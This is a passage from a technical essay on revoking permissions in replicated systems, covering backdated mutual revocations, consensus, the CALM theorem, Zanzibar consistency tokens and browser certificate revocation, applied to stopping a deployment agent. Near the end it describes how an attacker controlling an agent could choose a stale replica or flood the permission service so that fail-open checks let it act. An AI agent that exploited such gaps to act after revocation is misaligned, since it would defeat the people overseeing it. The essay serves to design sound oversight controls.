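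Backdating can defeat this rule too. Suppose Tom promoted Priya to administrator. He then writes a resignation and backdates it to before her promotion. If the replicas apply the resignation first, they treat her promotion as invalid because Tom no longer had the power to make it, so he removes an equal without revoking her role.

### What Matrix and Keyhive do

Jacob and Hartenstein based their model of *eventually consistent access control* on Matrix, which checks every event twice. A replica first checks whether the history an event links to authorizes it, and stores the event only if it does. That history can't change, so the result of the first check is permanent. The replica then sorts all its events into one order and applies each event only if the events before it authorize it. An event that arrives late can be sorted into any position its links allow, so the result of the second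 check is always provisional.

In one of their examples, a patient revokes an insurer's right to add to a shared health record. The insurer then adds a backdated refusal to pay for treatment. The refusal passes the first check because the insurer had the right at the point the refusal links to. But if the system sorts revocations ahead of other concurrent events, the refusal fails the second check and has no effect.

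That ordering protects against a backdated refusal, but it doesn't rank two revocations. Matrix favors the user with the higher power level. According to robin.town, it does so because such a user is more likely to be honest. *ERA* lists Matrix among the systems that use timestamps or event identifiers to decide between users with equal power.

A room's creator has an advantage under any of these rules, because they have been an administrator the longest and can backdate the furthest. *Project Hydra* (2025), Matrix's account of a security overhaul, reports that creators had always been able to dominate other administrators, even after leaving the room or giving up the administrator role. Version 12 of the room format makes this power explicit by ranking creators above everyone else. A room can have several creators, all named in its first event, and none can lose creator status, so they can't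 revoke each other's permissions. If a creator turns hostile, the other members have to upgrade the room or start a new one.

The overhaul also fixed a bug that could restore old permissions without any revocation to explain the change. People reappeared in rooms they had left, or a room's access rules reverted to an earlier version. The bug affected several public rooms, but *Project Hydra* reports no known attacks and says only rooms shared with untrusted servers were at risk.

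Keyhive is a project by the research lab Ink & Switch to add access control to collaborative documents. Its published plans do not yet settle how to handle mutual revocation. *Welcome to the Keyhive* asks what should happen if a document's only two administrators revoke each other and one is malicious, but leaves the answer for a later post. Another Ink & Switch entry lists enforcing revocations on backdated content as ongoing work. Automerge, the document library that uses Keyhive, labels the integration alpha software.

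### An arbiter that closes the past

Since the graph can't show who retaliated, *ERA* proposes adding a witness called a *finality arbiter*, a replica that both administrators trust. From time to time, the arbiter publishes the identifiers of the latest events it holds. This closes an *epoch*, which contains those events and all earlier ones not already in an epoch. All replicas then sort events by epoch first, regardless of the order their links indicate.

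Suppose the arbiter receives Priya's revocation and closes an epoch. Tom's backdated revocation arrives later and falls into the next epoch. The replicas apply it after his removal, when he no longer has the power to remove anyone. Replicas can record changes without waiting for the arbiter, so they keep working if it goes offline.

Until an epoch closes, though, the old problems remain. If Tom retaliates quickly enough, both revocations land in the same epoch and the ordinary tie-break decides between them. The arbiter could leave him less time by closing an epoch whenever somebody loses a role. But the arbiter goes by the order in which events reach it, which may differ from the order in which they happened, so an honest administrator can also lose. If Tom revoked Priya's role first but a network fault delayed his message to the arbiter, his revocation falls into the later epoch and fails.

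An application can let routine actions proceed immediately and make sensitive ones wait until their epoch closes. For a production deployment, waiting would prevent a later duel from reversing the permission after the build has gone live. It would also block deployments whenever the arbiter is unreachable.

The arbiter could cheat by delaying events or by publishing two conflicting epochs, which would rewrite the order. It signs its epochs, so anyone holding two that conflict can prove it cheated, and the replicas can switch to a backup arbiter. Switching doesn't restore the original order, because the backup may have divided the events differently. Encrypting the events would make it harder for the arbiter to favor one side, but someone still has to choose an arbiter that both sides trust.

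### Letting people revoke only what they passed on

GUARDTs, the data-sharing system by Kuessner and colleagues, prevents people from revoking each other's permissions by restricting who can revoke what. Every permission is a delegation that names the earlier delegation it came from, and the chain leads back to the person who created the data. People can pass on only rights they hold. They can revoke a delegation only if they made it or it descends from one they made.

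In the stolen-tablet example, Alice owns a travel plan for engineers who inspect industrial plants. She gives Bob access to all the inspection notes, and Bob gives Eve, a customer's shift engineer, access to the entry for one valve. When a thief takes Eve's tablet, Alice can revoke the access Bob gave Eve because Bob's own rights came from Alice.

The replicas keep the tablet's first update, which Alice had seen when she revoked access. They discard the second, which she had not seen, because accepting it would also mean accepting anything the thief backdated. They also discard a third update, because it links to the revocation but still relies on the revoked delegation. Software that follows the protocol would never produce such an update.

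The rule for reading is more generous, as this table shows:

| When the update was made | Does it stand if it relied on the revoked grant? | May the revoked device still receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the revocation | Yes | Yes |
| Concurrently with it | No | Yes |
| After it | No | No |

If Bob adds a note about the valve before he learns of the theft, the stolen tablet may still receive it. Once he receives the revocation, honest replicas will not send his new notes to the tablet under that delegation.

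If Alice gave Priya and Tom the same rights, neither could revoke the other's in this system, because neither set of rights came through the other person. They could pass some rights to each other and then revoke those at the same moment. Both revocations would take effect, because a revocation's validity does not depend on whether its author still has any rights. Priya and Tom would each keep the rights Alice gave them.

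That last feature also lets a removed member undo an update that another member has already accepted. Suppose Alice removes Bob, which also ends every delegation he made. Bob can still revoke Eve's access and backdate the revocation by omitting her first update from its links. The system then treats that update as concurrent with a valid revocation, so every replica discards it, even though Alice had accepted it. The paper's availability theorem allows this, since it guarantees that a valid write reaches every honest replica entitled to read it unless some revocation does not come after the write.

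Kuessner and colleagues also prove that colluding replicas can't gain more rights than honest ones gave them, that a write made under a revoked delegation survives only if it came before the revocation, and that honest replicas don't send data to devices without permission to read it. The proofs assume that the cryptography is sound and that honest replicas can eventually communicate. In their tests, an ordinary update took roughly 4% longer than in a system with signatures but no access control.

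A dishonest delegator can also backdate a revocation so far that the saved snapshots, which are meant to make late revocations faster to apply, slow the process down. When a revocation was concurrent with all 100,000 updates, applying it took 236 milliseconds with the snapshot and 147 without it.

Alice's authority is permanent, like that of a Matrix room creator. If the thief had taken her device, no one in the system could have revoked the device's rights.

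### Who should be able to stop the agent?

Under revoke-wins, anyone who can revoke permissions can halt an agent, including a thief with a stolen account. The delegation rule in GUARDTs limits that power, but it would also block the revocation that build 42 needed. The reviewer's right to approve deployments did not come from the security engineer, so the engineer could not revoke the approval. The company would have to grant the reviewer's authority through the engineer, or let her record a separate prohibition that overrides approvals.

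Separating the right to stop the agent from the right to remove administrators would be safer. If the engineer stops build 42 by mistake, an administrator can approve it again. If she can also remove every administrator, the mistake may be permanent. Many people can therefore hold the right to stop the agent, but removing administrators needs a clear superior or a slower procedure. Calimero Network's administrators can remove each other and leave a group without an owner, so its *Membership & Leave Operations* proposes a clear superior, a single Owner who can transfer the role.

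The company could also make the right to revoke revocable, so that it can deal with somebody who keeps stopping the agent without cause. *Towards System-Oriented Formal Verification of Local-First Access Control* (Jacob, Stuber and Hartenstein, 2026) specifies such a system. Whoever issues a revocation must cite a grant that allows them to revoke. The revocation cancels concurrent uses of the permission as well as later ones, because otherwise anyone could escape it by backdating their use.

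As a result, a later revocation can restore an action that the replicas have already undone. Suppose the agent changes a shared configuration file, and the engineer concurrently revokes its permission to do so. The replicas undo the change. An administrator who has seen the change but not the engineer's revocation then withdraws the engineer's right to revoke permissions. The two revocations are concurrent, so the engineer's loses its force and the agent's change comes back. Anything that relied on the file may have to change twice.

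Jacob and colleagues used a program verifier to check three simplified versions of their design. In the only version with revocations, everyone starts with permission to rename a group and only the group's creator can revoke that permission, so two people can never revoke each other. The researchers plan to let people pass on the right to revoke, and note that the system will then have to prevent or resolve mutual revocations.

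## Can putting permission changes in order prevent the conflict?

Priya and Tom could revoke each other because each replica accepted a change before the replicas had agreed on its place in the order. Instead of merging changes afterward, the replicas can agree on the order first. They keep one numbered list of changes, and a change takes effect only once it is on the list, so one of any two revocations always comes first.

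Jacob and Hartenstein call the ideal *linearizable access control*. The whole system behaves as though one central machine stored the rules, decided every request and enforced every decision in a single order. Nobody can insert an entry earlier in that order, so information that arrives later never overturns an earlier decision. One real machine could provide this, but the agent couldn't get decisions whenever that machine failed. Several replicas can behave like one machine by using *consensus*, a procedure for agreeing on the next entry even if some of them crash or lose messages.

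### How a majority commits a revocation

Suppose A, B and C use consensus, and A is the leader, the replica that proposes new entries. The ten o'clock approval of build 42 is entry 6. C then loses contact with the others.

1. The engineer sends her revocation to A, which proposes it as entry 7.
2. A stores the entry and sends it to B and C. Only B replies that it has stored it too.
3. A and B are a majority of the three replicas, so A marks the entry as committed and tells the engineer that her revocation has succeeded.
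4. The agent asks A whether it may deploy. A confirms with B that it is still the leader, and then answers no.

Any two majorities of three replicas share at least one member. C therefore can't commit a different entry 7, because it would need A or B to help. This works when replicas crash or stop responding. If some might send false messages, Jacob and Hartenstein give a limit of fewer than a third of the replicas, so the company would need at least four machines to withstand one faulty replica of this kind.

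An agreed order may still not give the engineer what she wanted. If the reviewer's renewal reaches A after the engineer's revocation, it becomes entry 8, and a rule that follows the latest entry lets the agent deploy. This is still last-writer-wins, with a more reliable way to decide which write came last. The replicas all agree, but the reviewer has overridden a warning without seeing it.

A conditional write prevents this. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's permission system, which lets a program read an object's permissions together with a "lock" record. The program's change succeeds only if nobody has altered the lock since the read. The reviewer's renewal relied on entry 6, so entry 7 would make it fail. The reviewer would then see the revocation and have to decide again.

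Consensus also stops Tom from backdating, because he no longer chooses where his revocation goes in the order. If Priya's revocation of Tom is entry 7, he isn't an administrator at entry 8. Consensus settles this order before either change takes effect, whereas the arbiter in *ERA* settles it afterwards. But the first revocation to reach the leader still takes effect, so a thief with Tom's password can remove Priya by acting first.

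C, meanwhile, can safely answer only a few questions. It can report that build 42 had approval as of entry 6. If revocations are permanent, it can also refuse any grant whose revocation is already on its list. It can't safely allow the deployment, and it can't accept changes. Weber and Bieniusa point out that an application must wait until a partition ends to change a strongly consistent policy. That applies to revocations as well as approvals, so an engineer who can reach only C can't record her objection.

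A company may let each replica answer checks from its own copy of the list to save time. C then finds the approval in entry 6 and makes the same wrongful grant as before. This happens even though the consensus procedure worked correctly, because the procedure governs only what goes on the list, and C is reading an old copy. A leader can make the same mistake. If the fault had isolated A instead, B and C could have chosen a new leader and committed a revocation that never reached A. This is why A checked with B in step 4.

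### Why a missing revocation is hard to establish

The CALM theorem, short for "consistency as logical monotonicity", identifies the programs that can do without coordination. As Hellerstein (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, written with Peter Alvaro, states it, a program can run consistently on several machines without coordination exactly when it is monotonic. A program P is monotonic if, for any sets of input S and T,

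S ⊆ T implies P(S) ⊆ P(T).

In other words, more input can add to the output but never take anything away.

Let g1 be the ten o'clock approval and r the revocation. The query "which builds has anyone ever approved?" returns {42} from both {g1} and {g1, r}. C can answer it alone, since a later record may add a build but can't remove one. The query "which builds may the agent deploy?" returns {42} from {g1} but an empty set from {g1, r}. Adding r removes a build from the result because this query depends on there being no revocation.

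Hellerstein illustrates the difference with two routine database jobs. Deadlock detection looks for transactions that are waiting for each other in a circle. A machine that finds a circle can report it at once, because more information can only reveal more circles. Garbage collection deletes objects that nothing refers to. A machine that finds no reference to an object has to check with all the others, since any of them might hold one. A replica that finds no revocation has to check with the other replicas for the same reason.

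In the theorem, a program is "consistent" if its outcome doesn't depend on the order or grouping in which messages arrive, so a consistent program can still give an out-of-date answer. "Coordination" means the messages a program needs no matter how its data is spread out, even if one machine holds all of it. For example, even if C had every record, it would still need to send messages to A and B to check whether they had any more.

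The original proof, by Ameloot and colleagues, covers networks of machines that run database queries. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) notes that people had been applying the theorem well beyond that setting. It proves the theorem for any function whose inputs and outputs have an order, and extends it to systems that may choose between several permitted outputs. Gilbert and Lynch's result about partitions follows as a special case.

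In this more general version, whether a program is monotonic depends on what counts as growth in its output. Suppose a permission's status can move only from "undecided" to "approved" to "revoked". A revocation then moves the status forward, so the program that reports the status is monotonic, and the replicas can share it without coordination. But "approved" still isn't safe to act on, because an agent that deploys on an approval treats it as final, and a later revocation can't undo the deployment.

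To act safely, the system needs what Hellerstein calls a *commitment*, an irrevocable decision that rules out something still possible. In the paper's example, two of three voters have chosen different candidates and the third hasn't voted yet. An official can announce "no majority so far" without a commitment, because that doesn't rule out a winner. To announce "no majority" as the final result, the official has to close the polls and exclude the third ballot.

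A service that lets the agent deploy build 42 has to set a cutoff and treat any revocation that isn't on the ordered list of permission changes by then as too late. Coordination can set that cutoff, but it can't establish that no revocation will come afterward. Checking the list again just before the build goes live moves the cutoff later.

### Making a check as fresh as the content

Many checks don't need the latest permissions, only permissions recent enough for the content they protect. Zanzibar uses this to avoid most long-distance coordination. It handles permissions for Google services including Drive, Calendar and YouTube, and OpenFGA's *What is Google Zanzibar?* describes it as the source of the design that OpenFGA, another permission system, implements. Pang and colleagues wanted to prevent what they call the "new enemy" problem:

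1. Alice removes Bob from the people who can read a document.
2. She then asks Charlie to add new, secret material to it.
3. Bob opens the document. The check uses a copy of the permissions from before his removal, so he can read the secret.

The system here has applied old permissions to new content. A merge rule can't help because no two records conflict. Always checking against the latest permissions would prevent the error, but Pang and colleagues rejected that approach because it needs slow worldwide synchronization and makes the service less available.

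Instead, each version of the document carries a consistency token, which Google calls a *zookie*. When Charlie saves his changes, the application asks Zanzibar to check his permission against the latest records. Zanzibar returns a token containing the time of that check, and the application stores it with the new text. When Bob tries to read that text, the application sends the token back, and Zanzibar has to use permissions at least as recent as the time inside it. Alice removed Bob before Charlie saved, so

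time of removal < time in token ≤ time of the permissions used,

and the check finds that Bob no longer has access.

The times come from Spanner, a Google database that gives a later timestamp to any change that depended on an earlier one. This is a form of *causal ordering*. It works even if Alice asked Charlie by phone and no computer recorded the connection.

The token doesn't make a revocation immediate. If Alice removes Bob and nobody edits the document afterwards, the document's token is older than his removal, and a check using old permissions may still let him in. This is usually tolerable for a document, since Bob could already have read that version. It's much less tolerable for build 42, which the company finished before the engineer revoked permission to deploy it. A token stored with the build would be older than the revocation, so C could satisfy it with the ten o'clock approval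 and let the agent deploy.

Zanzibar's check for edits would suit a deployment better, because it takes no token and always uses the latest permissions. Alternatively, the engineer could send the deployment service the token that Zanzibar returns when she records her revocation, and the service could require permissions at least that recent. But getting the token to the service is the same problem as getting the revocation to C.

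Fresh permissions can also expose old content. Suppose Alice deletes a secret paragraph and then gives Bob access. A server that applies the new permissions to its old copy of the document will show him the paragraph. A zookie limits only how old the permissions may be, so the application has to prevent this itself. Weber and Bieniusa prevent it by keeping permissions and data in one database that preserves causal order, and by checking the permission and carrying out the operation as a single step.

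Searches across many documents are another gap. AuthZed, whose product SpiceDB builds on the Zanzibar design, stores a token with each document, so such a search has no single token to send. AuthZed's *consistency is the key to performance and safety* recommends using the fastest check for these searches, because a user would at worst see the title of a document they used to have access to. This is reasonable for an agent only if it gets a fresh check before acting on anything in the results.

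### Policy that travels with the data

Researchers were looking for ways to avoid up-front agreement on permissions long before Zanzibar. Samarati, Ammann and Jajodia (1994), in *Propagation of Authorizations in Distributed Database Systems*, studied how permission changes spread between database sites. Their 1996 paper, *Maintaining Replicated Authorizations in Distributed Database Systems*, presents an *optimistic* algorithm. Each site applies a change without first getting the other sites' agreement, and the algorithm keeps the sites' authorization tables consistent as they change.

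*Policy-based Access Control for Weakly Consistent Replication* (Wobber, Rodeheffer and Terry, 2010) covers devices that share data but don't fully trust each other, such as a family's computers and phones. Its design stores each device's policy statements as ordinary data, signed by the device that issued them, so a revocation spreads the same way as a photo or a contact.

They show how this can leave two replicas permanently different. Suppose replica A has received a revocation of a phone's right to edit the contacts, but replica B hasn't. B accepts an edit from the phone and passes it to A, which rejects it. A then sends B the revocation. B stops accepting edits from the phone but keeps the one it already has. The two replicas now have the same policy but different contacts.

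The remedy is for a replica to recheck everything it accepted earlier when it receives a revocation, so B drops the edit. If a replica rejects an edit because it hasn't received a recent grant, the sender also has to keep resending the edit until the grant arrives.

Wobber and colleagues avoid conflicts between the policy statements themselves by restricting which statements people can make. All authority comes from a single root, called the collection manager. Policies can't contain prohibitions, and nobody can revoke a revocation or take away the right to revoke, so replicas with the same statements reach the same decision, whatever order the statements arrived in. The single root also prevents "policy wars", in which independent authorities revoke each other.

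A revocation can specify which versions of the data it doesn't affect. The owner of a stolen phone can then revoke the phone's rights without losing the contacts added on it before the theft.

The paper describes its logic as monotone except for revocations, which require coordination under the CALM theorem. The system works without coordination, so it does not guarantee that a replica uses the latest policy.

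### What an agreed order leaves undecided

Coordination prevents conflicting final records, along with the duels and backdating that come with them. But a replica that can't reach the others must still either refuse requests or rely on old records. The company can decide in advance who bears the consequences.

Let W be the number of replicas that must store a revocation before it counts, and R the number that must answer before the agent may act. With three replicas, if R + W is more than 3, every check includes at least one replica that has the revocation. Three settings satisfy this with nothing to spare:

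| W | R | An engineer who can reach only C | An agent that can reach only C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Can revoke | Must wait or be refused |
| 2 | 2 | Cannot revoke | Must wait or be refused |
| 3 | 1 | Cannot revoke | May deploy |

With W = 3, no revocation can be completed without C, so C's "yes" never contradicts a completed revocation. But an engineer who can reach only A and B couldn't stop the build. With W = 1, she can stop it from any machine, but one broken machine blocks every deployment. W = 1 therefore seems better for rare, dangerous actions and poor for routine tool calls. Overlap alone doesn't put concurrent changes in order, so the company would still want consensus for recording approvals.

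Google's figures give an idea of the delays involved. Zanzibar keeps copies in more than 30 locations, but only five replicas vote on changes, all in the eastern and central United States and within 25 milliseconds of each other. Over a week in December 2018, checks that could use permissions more than ten seconds old had a median time of 3 milliseconds, and 95% finished within about 9.5 milliseconds. For checks that needed fresher permissions, the median was about the same, but it took 60 milliseconds for 95% to finish. The median change to a permission took 127 milliseconds.

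Weber and Bieniusa consider a central permission server impractical even when messages take around 10 milliseconds, because the application has to wait for the server at every database operation. An agent deploying software could easily wait 60 milliseconds, or even 127, so avoiding the delay is a weak reason to let it use old permissions for an action like that.

Pang and colleagues made availability a goal for Zanzibar because services have to deny access when they get no authorization, and they report that it stayed above 99.999% for three years. They count a check as successful if it finishes within 5 seconds, or within 15 if it needs fresh permissions. The longer limit allows for the 10 seconds Spanner can take to choose a new leader. The result is an average across dozens of clusters with more than 10,000 servers in total. A company with three machines can't expect the same availability,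 and if one machine is cut off from the other two, an agent that can reach only that machine gets no benefit from the average.

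## What should a browser do when it cannot check a certificate?

A web browser opening a bank's website is in much the same position as C, since it may be unable to find out whether a record's issuer has withdrawn it. Browser makers have tried both accepting and refusing records the browser cannot check, and researchers have measured the results across hundreds of thousands of websites.

The record is a *certificate*, a statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular domain name. A *certificate authority* (CA) signs it. The bank's server proves that it holds the matching private key, and the browser then treats the connection as genuine. If a thief copies the private key, the thief's server can pass the same test, so the bank asks the CA to revoke the certificate. A certificate establishes identity rather than granting permission to act, but in both cases the revocation has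 to reach whoever relies on the old record.

### How long the news of a revocation takes

CAs have two main ways to announce revocations. A *certificate revocation list* (CRL) is a signed list of the serial numbers of certificates a CA has revoked. A browser has to download the whole list to look up one certificate, and *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* (Chung, Lok et al., 2018) mentions lists as large as 76 megabytes. The *Online Certificate Status Protocol* (OCSP) lets a browser ask about a single certificate instead. The CA's server, called a responder, returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", along with the dates between which the browser may rely on it.

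Those dates create a staleness window, the time between a revocation and the moment the last browser stops accepting the certificate. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, rules agreed by CAs and browser makers, gives a CA 24 hours to revoke a certificate once the CA has evidence that somebody has stolen the key, and up to five days for less urgent problems such as inaccurate information. An OCSP answer may be valid for up to ten days.

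Suppose the bank reports the theft at noon on Tuesday. The CA may take until noon on Wednesday to revoke the certificate. Just before then, its responder could sign a "good" answer that is valid for ten days. A browser holding that answer can keep accepting the certificate until Saturday of the following week, eleven days after the report, even though everyone has followed the rules and no message has been lost.

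With CRLs, the delay depends on when the browser last downloaded the list. The CA must publish a new list within 24 hours of recording a revocation, but a browser with an older copy won't find the bank's certificate on it.

### The case for each way of failing

A browser *soft-fails* if it accepts a certificate whose status it can't check, and *hard-fails* if it refuses. These are the web's terms for failing open and failing closed.

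Soft-fail is weak because an attacker can block the check. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* explains that a thief with a stolen key still needs some control over the victim's network connection, for example by running a Wi-Fi hotspot that sends a bank's visitors to a fake site. A thief who controls the hotspot can also block the browser's OCSP request. If no answer about an ordinary certificate came within two seconds, Firefox used to accept the certificate. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a blog post setting out plans for Chrome, compares soft-fail to a seat belt that may work 99% of the time but snaps in a crash.

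Hard-fail would stop this thief. He could still block the request, but that would only cut the victim off from the bank, which anyone running the hotspot can already do. Mozilla's stated goal was to hard-fail "to the greatest extent possible".

But most failed checks don't involve a thief. A hotel's Wi-Fi often blocks all traffic until the guest signs in on a secure page. A browser that hard-fails can't open that page, because the hotel blocks the OCSP responder until the guest has signed in. Hard-fail also makes every website depend on its CA's responder. An attacker who disabled that responder would cut users off from all the sites that rely on it, without attacking the sites' own networks.

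Even when an online check succeeds, it shows the CA which site a person at a particular internet address is visiting, and it delays the page. ImperialViolet put the median successful OCSP check at about 300 milliseconds in 2012, and the mean at nearly a second. A 2016 study cited by Chung and colleagues found a median of only 20 milliseconds, largely because CAs had started using content delivery networks, which keep copies of the answers close to users.

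### How often would hard-fail block a working site?

The best evidence here is from 2018, and the web has changed a good deal since then. Every hour from 25 April to 4 September, Chung and colleagues sent OCSP requests about 14,634 certificates to 536 responders from six locations around the world. The average failure rate ranged from 2.2% for requests from Virginia to 5.7% for requests from São Paulo. Over the four months, 36.8% of the responders had at least one outage visible from at least one location.

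A few responders served a great many sites. When those run by the CA Comodo failed for two hours on the first day, clients in Oregon, Sydney and Seoul couldn't check the certificates of about 163,000 of the million most popular domains. Some failures in a single place lasted much longer. A client in São Paulo couldn't get the status of a certificate belonging to Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, until the responder's operator fixed the fault at the end of August.

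These figures overstate how many sites hard-fail would have blocked, because the test client requested a new answer every hour. Outages typically lasted a few hours and the median answer was valid for a week, so a browser or server that kept earlier answers could have continued through most outages. The researchers also had about 60 hours of logs from two locations of Akamai, a large content delivery network. Its servers contacted only about 20 responders, and every request succeeded. Hard-fail looks much more practical if a well-connected server collects the answers in advance than if each browser requests them while a user waits for a page.

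The answer a browser receives can also be wrong. Chung and colleagues compared OCSP answers with CRLs for about 727,000 revoked certificates. Responders at five CAs returned "good" for a total of eleven certificates that were on the same CA's CRL. Another responder returned "unknown" for all 5,375 certificates checked. Two of the CAs explained that they kept separate databases for the two services. Replicas inside one organization disagreed, and neither soft-fail nor hard-fail would have caught the wrong "good" answers, because the check appeared to have succeeded.

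### Making the website bring the answer

With *OCSP stapling*, the website makes the request instead of the browser. The bank's server regularly gets a signed answer about its own certificate and sends both to each visitor. The browser doesn't have to contact the CA, so the page loads sooner and the CA can't see who is visiting. A hotel's sign-in page can also staple an answer.

Stapling alone doesn't stop the thief, whose fake site can leave the answer out. *Must-Staple*, a mark inside the certificate, was meant to fix this by requiring the browser to refuse the connection unless the server sends a valid answer. The thief can't remove the mark, because the CA's signature covers it. Hard-fail then applies only to sites whose owners have chosen it, and a responder outage does no harm unless it lasts until the server's current answer expires.

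For this to work, CAs, browsers and web servers all had to support it. In 2018, only 29,709 of about 113 million valid certificates, or roughly 0.02%, had the mark. Chung and colleagues set up a site with a Must-Staple certificate, turned stapling off and visited the site with the main browsers. Only Firefox, on desktop computers and Android, refused to connect. The others accepted the certificate without sending an OCSP request of their own.

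The server software had faults that would have turned minor problems into outages. Nginx sent no answer to the first visitor, so Firefox would have refused a good site. Apache made the first visitor wait while it fetched an answer. If the responder later failed, Apache threw away a still-valid answer, and at other times it kept sending expired ones. A site owner who turned on Must-Staple would therefore have risked losing visitors in Firefox without protecting users of other browsers.

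Let's Encrypt, a free CA that had issued 97% of the Must-Staple certificates in the 2018 study, stopped supporting the mark in 2025. *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* (Aas, 2024) attributes the decision to the lack of wide browser support after many years and the serious risk of downtime from popular web servers. The failure is better evidence of how hard it is to get so many parties to change their software than of a flaw in the design.

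### Sending the revocations in advance

Browser makers can also collect revocations themselves and send them to every browser in advance, as Chrome does with its *CRLSet*. ImperialViolet argues for this approach because an attacker has to block an online check only during the attack, but has to block a pushed list continuously from the moment of revocation. A thief with a hotspot can easily block the check but is unlikely to have blocked the list, since most victims will have used another network in the meantime.

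The difficulty is the size of the revocation lists. In August 2025, Mozilla's *CRLite* counted about 3,000 active CRLs, totalling 300 megabytes and covering around four million revocations. A CRLSet is about 600 kilobytes and holds roughly 35,000 revocations, or 1% of the total. Chrome's developers were comfortable leaving out most revocations because they expected the vast majority to be administrative, such as a site replacing a certificate it no longer used.

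Mozilla argues that no one can reliably pick out the important revocations. About half come without a reason code, and the codes that CAs do provide are often ambiguous. Some site owners may also prefer not to reveal that they have lost a key. Mozilla's system, CRLite, therefore covers every revoked certificate in the public logs of issued certificates. It compresses the set so that Firefox downloads an average of about 300 kilobytes a day, through a 4-megabyte snapshot every 45 days and small updates in between. Firefox updates its copy every 12 hours and checks each new connection against it locally, so no outside party sees the lookup.

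A CRLSet contains only 1% of revocations, so a missing entry is weak evidence that a certificate is still good. Even a complete list goes out of date, and a browser that has missed several updates finds no entry for the bank's certificate and accepts it, just as C accepts the ten o'clock approval. Pushed lists therefore still fail open, but an attacker has to work much harder to make them fail.

### Letting certificates run out

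Expiry doesn't depend on a message that a thief could block, because the browser compares the date in the certificate with its own clock. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) used this argument to shorten certificate lifetimes. It calls expiry "incredibly reliable". It describes status services as unreliable, partly because several parties have to act before a revocation protects anyone. Twenty-five CAs voted for the change, none against, and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted for it.

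If a thief steals a key at a random point in a certificate's life and the revocation never reaches the victim's browser, the certificate remains usable for half its lifetime on average:

| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | Average time left after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
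| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |

The last column assumes that the site uses a new key when it renews. If the owner hasn't noticed the theft and keeps the old key, the thief can use the new certificate too, because websites send their certificates to every visitor.

Expiry fails closed, so it can also cut people off from working sites. But a site that starts renewing its 47-day certificate after 30 days has 17 days to wait out an outage at the CA, while a browser making an online check has a few seconds. The greater danger is an owner who doesn't automate renewal. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes a warning from TWCA, a Taiwanese CA that abstained, that some of these owners might stop using encrypted connections. Their visitors would be less safe than they were with long-lived certificates.

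The rules don't require CAs to revoke certificates that last only a few days. The limit was first ten days and was later cut to seven. Mozilla argues that a status check adds nothing when the certificate expires as soon as an OCSP response would.

### What browsers do now

Online checks have mostly disappeared. CAs have been free to drop OCSP since March 2024, and Let's Encrypt turned off its service on 6 August 2025. The service had handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak earlier that year. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason for the shutdown, because a court could compel a CA to collect records of who visited which site. Let's Encrypt now publishes its revocations only in CRLs, which browser makers can collect and pass on.

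Firefox has used CRLite on desktop since version 137, and Mozilla scheduled OCSP checks to end in version 142 for certificates that verify only control of a domain. As CRLite took over 80% of checks, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds.

Chrome doesn't generally check online whether a certificate has been revoked. It uses lists called CRLSets, which the Chromium Projects' *CRLSets* describes as mainly a way to block certificates quickly in an emergency. Edge uses CRLSets too, and Microsoft's *Enable online OCSP/CRL checks* says online checks bring no significant security benefit. An organization can turn on these checks in Edge, but they soft-fail, meaning the browser accepts the certificate if it can't get an answer. A US government security guide for Edge still requires the checks to be turned on, according to STIG Viewer's *Online revocation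 checks must be performed* (2026).

Apple periodically sends its devices a list of revoked certificates drawn from CAs' CRLs, but the list may have gaps. In *Information on macOS tracking/updating of CRLs*, a developer reports that Safari on a new installation of macOS opened a test site with a revoked certificate, while Chrome and Firefox usually blocked the site. This is one person's test of one site, and Apple's engineer declined to explain the result.

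The disagreement over which revocations matter may return. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) outlines a new kind of quantum-resistant certificate for Chrome. Under that plan, a new system would replace CRLs, and the revocation rules would cover only compromised keys.

### What carries over to agents

The argument against soft-fail applies to an agent whenever somebody who would benefit from a wrongful grant can make the check fail. Suppose an attacker has taken control of the deployment agent. If the agent can choose which replica to contact, it can pick C. If it can flood the permission service until checks time out, a rule that allows actions after a timeout lets it take any action. Soft-fail is less risky for a company whose checks fail only through ordinary faults, but the company would need a good reason to believe that attackers can't make them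 fail.

The argument against hard-fail is weaker inside a company. Public browsers have to work with every hotel network and every CA, while a company runs its own agents, replicas and network. Chrome makes a similar distinction by offering an optional hard-fail setting for certificates from CAs that an organization has installed itself. Tenable's *CIS Google Chrome L2 v2.1.0*, a security checklist, recommends turning this setting on, though it notes that an outage of the organization's responder will then block its sites.

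Pushing revocations to every service that carries out an agent's actions would also be easier than on the web. A company is unlikely to have four million revocations, so it could send the full list without elaborate compression. However, it would have to send updates far more often. Twelve hours is a reasonable interval for a browser, but an agent making ten calls a second could make 432,000 calls in that time. Short-lived credentials for agents would limit the damage from a missed update, as short-lived certificates do.

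When a browser refuses a certificate, the person using it can usually switch to another network, phone the bank or come back later. A wrong refusal or acceptance affects one connection to one site. An unattended agent that is refused permission may do nothing but retry until somebody notices that the work has stopped. If it is wrongly granted permission, it can take a long series of actions on the same open connection. This is another reason to check permissions at each tool call, and not only when the connection opens, which is when browsers check certificates.

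## How long can an agent keep using a revoked token?

Checking permission at each tool call helps only if the check can detect the revocation. An agent often carries an *access token*, a string that represents a grant, and presents it to every service it calls. Under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, an *authorization server* issues the token, and the service that receives it accepts or rejects it. Even after the engineer revokes the agent's permission to deploy build 42, the token stays in the agent's memory. How long it keeps working depends on how the deployment service checks it.

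### Checking a token locally or asking its issuer

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) distinguishes two styles of token. A *self-contained* token contains the permission, so the deployment service can check it without contacting another server. A *handle* is only a reference to a record on the authorization server, so the service must query that server each time the agent presents the handle.

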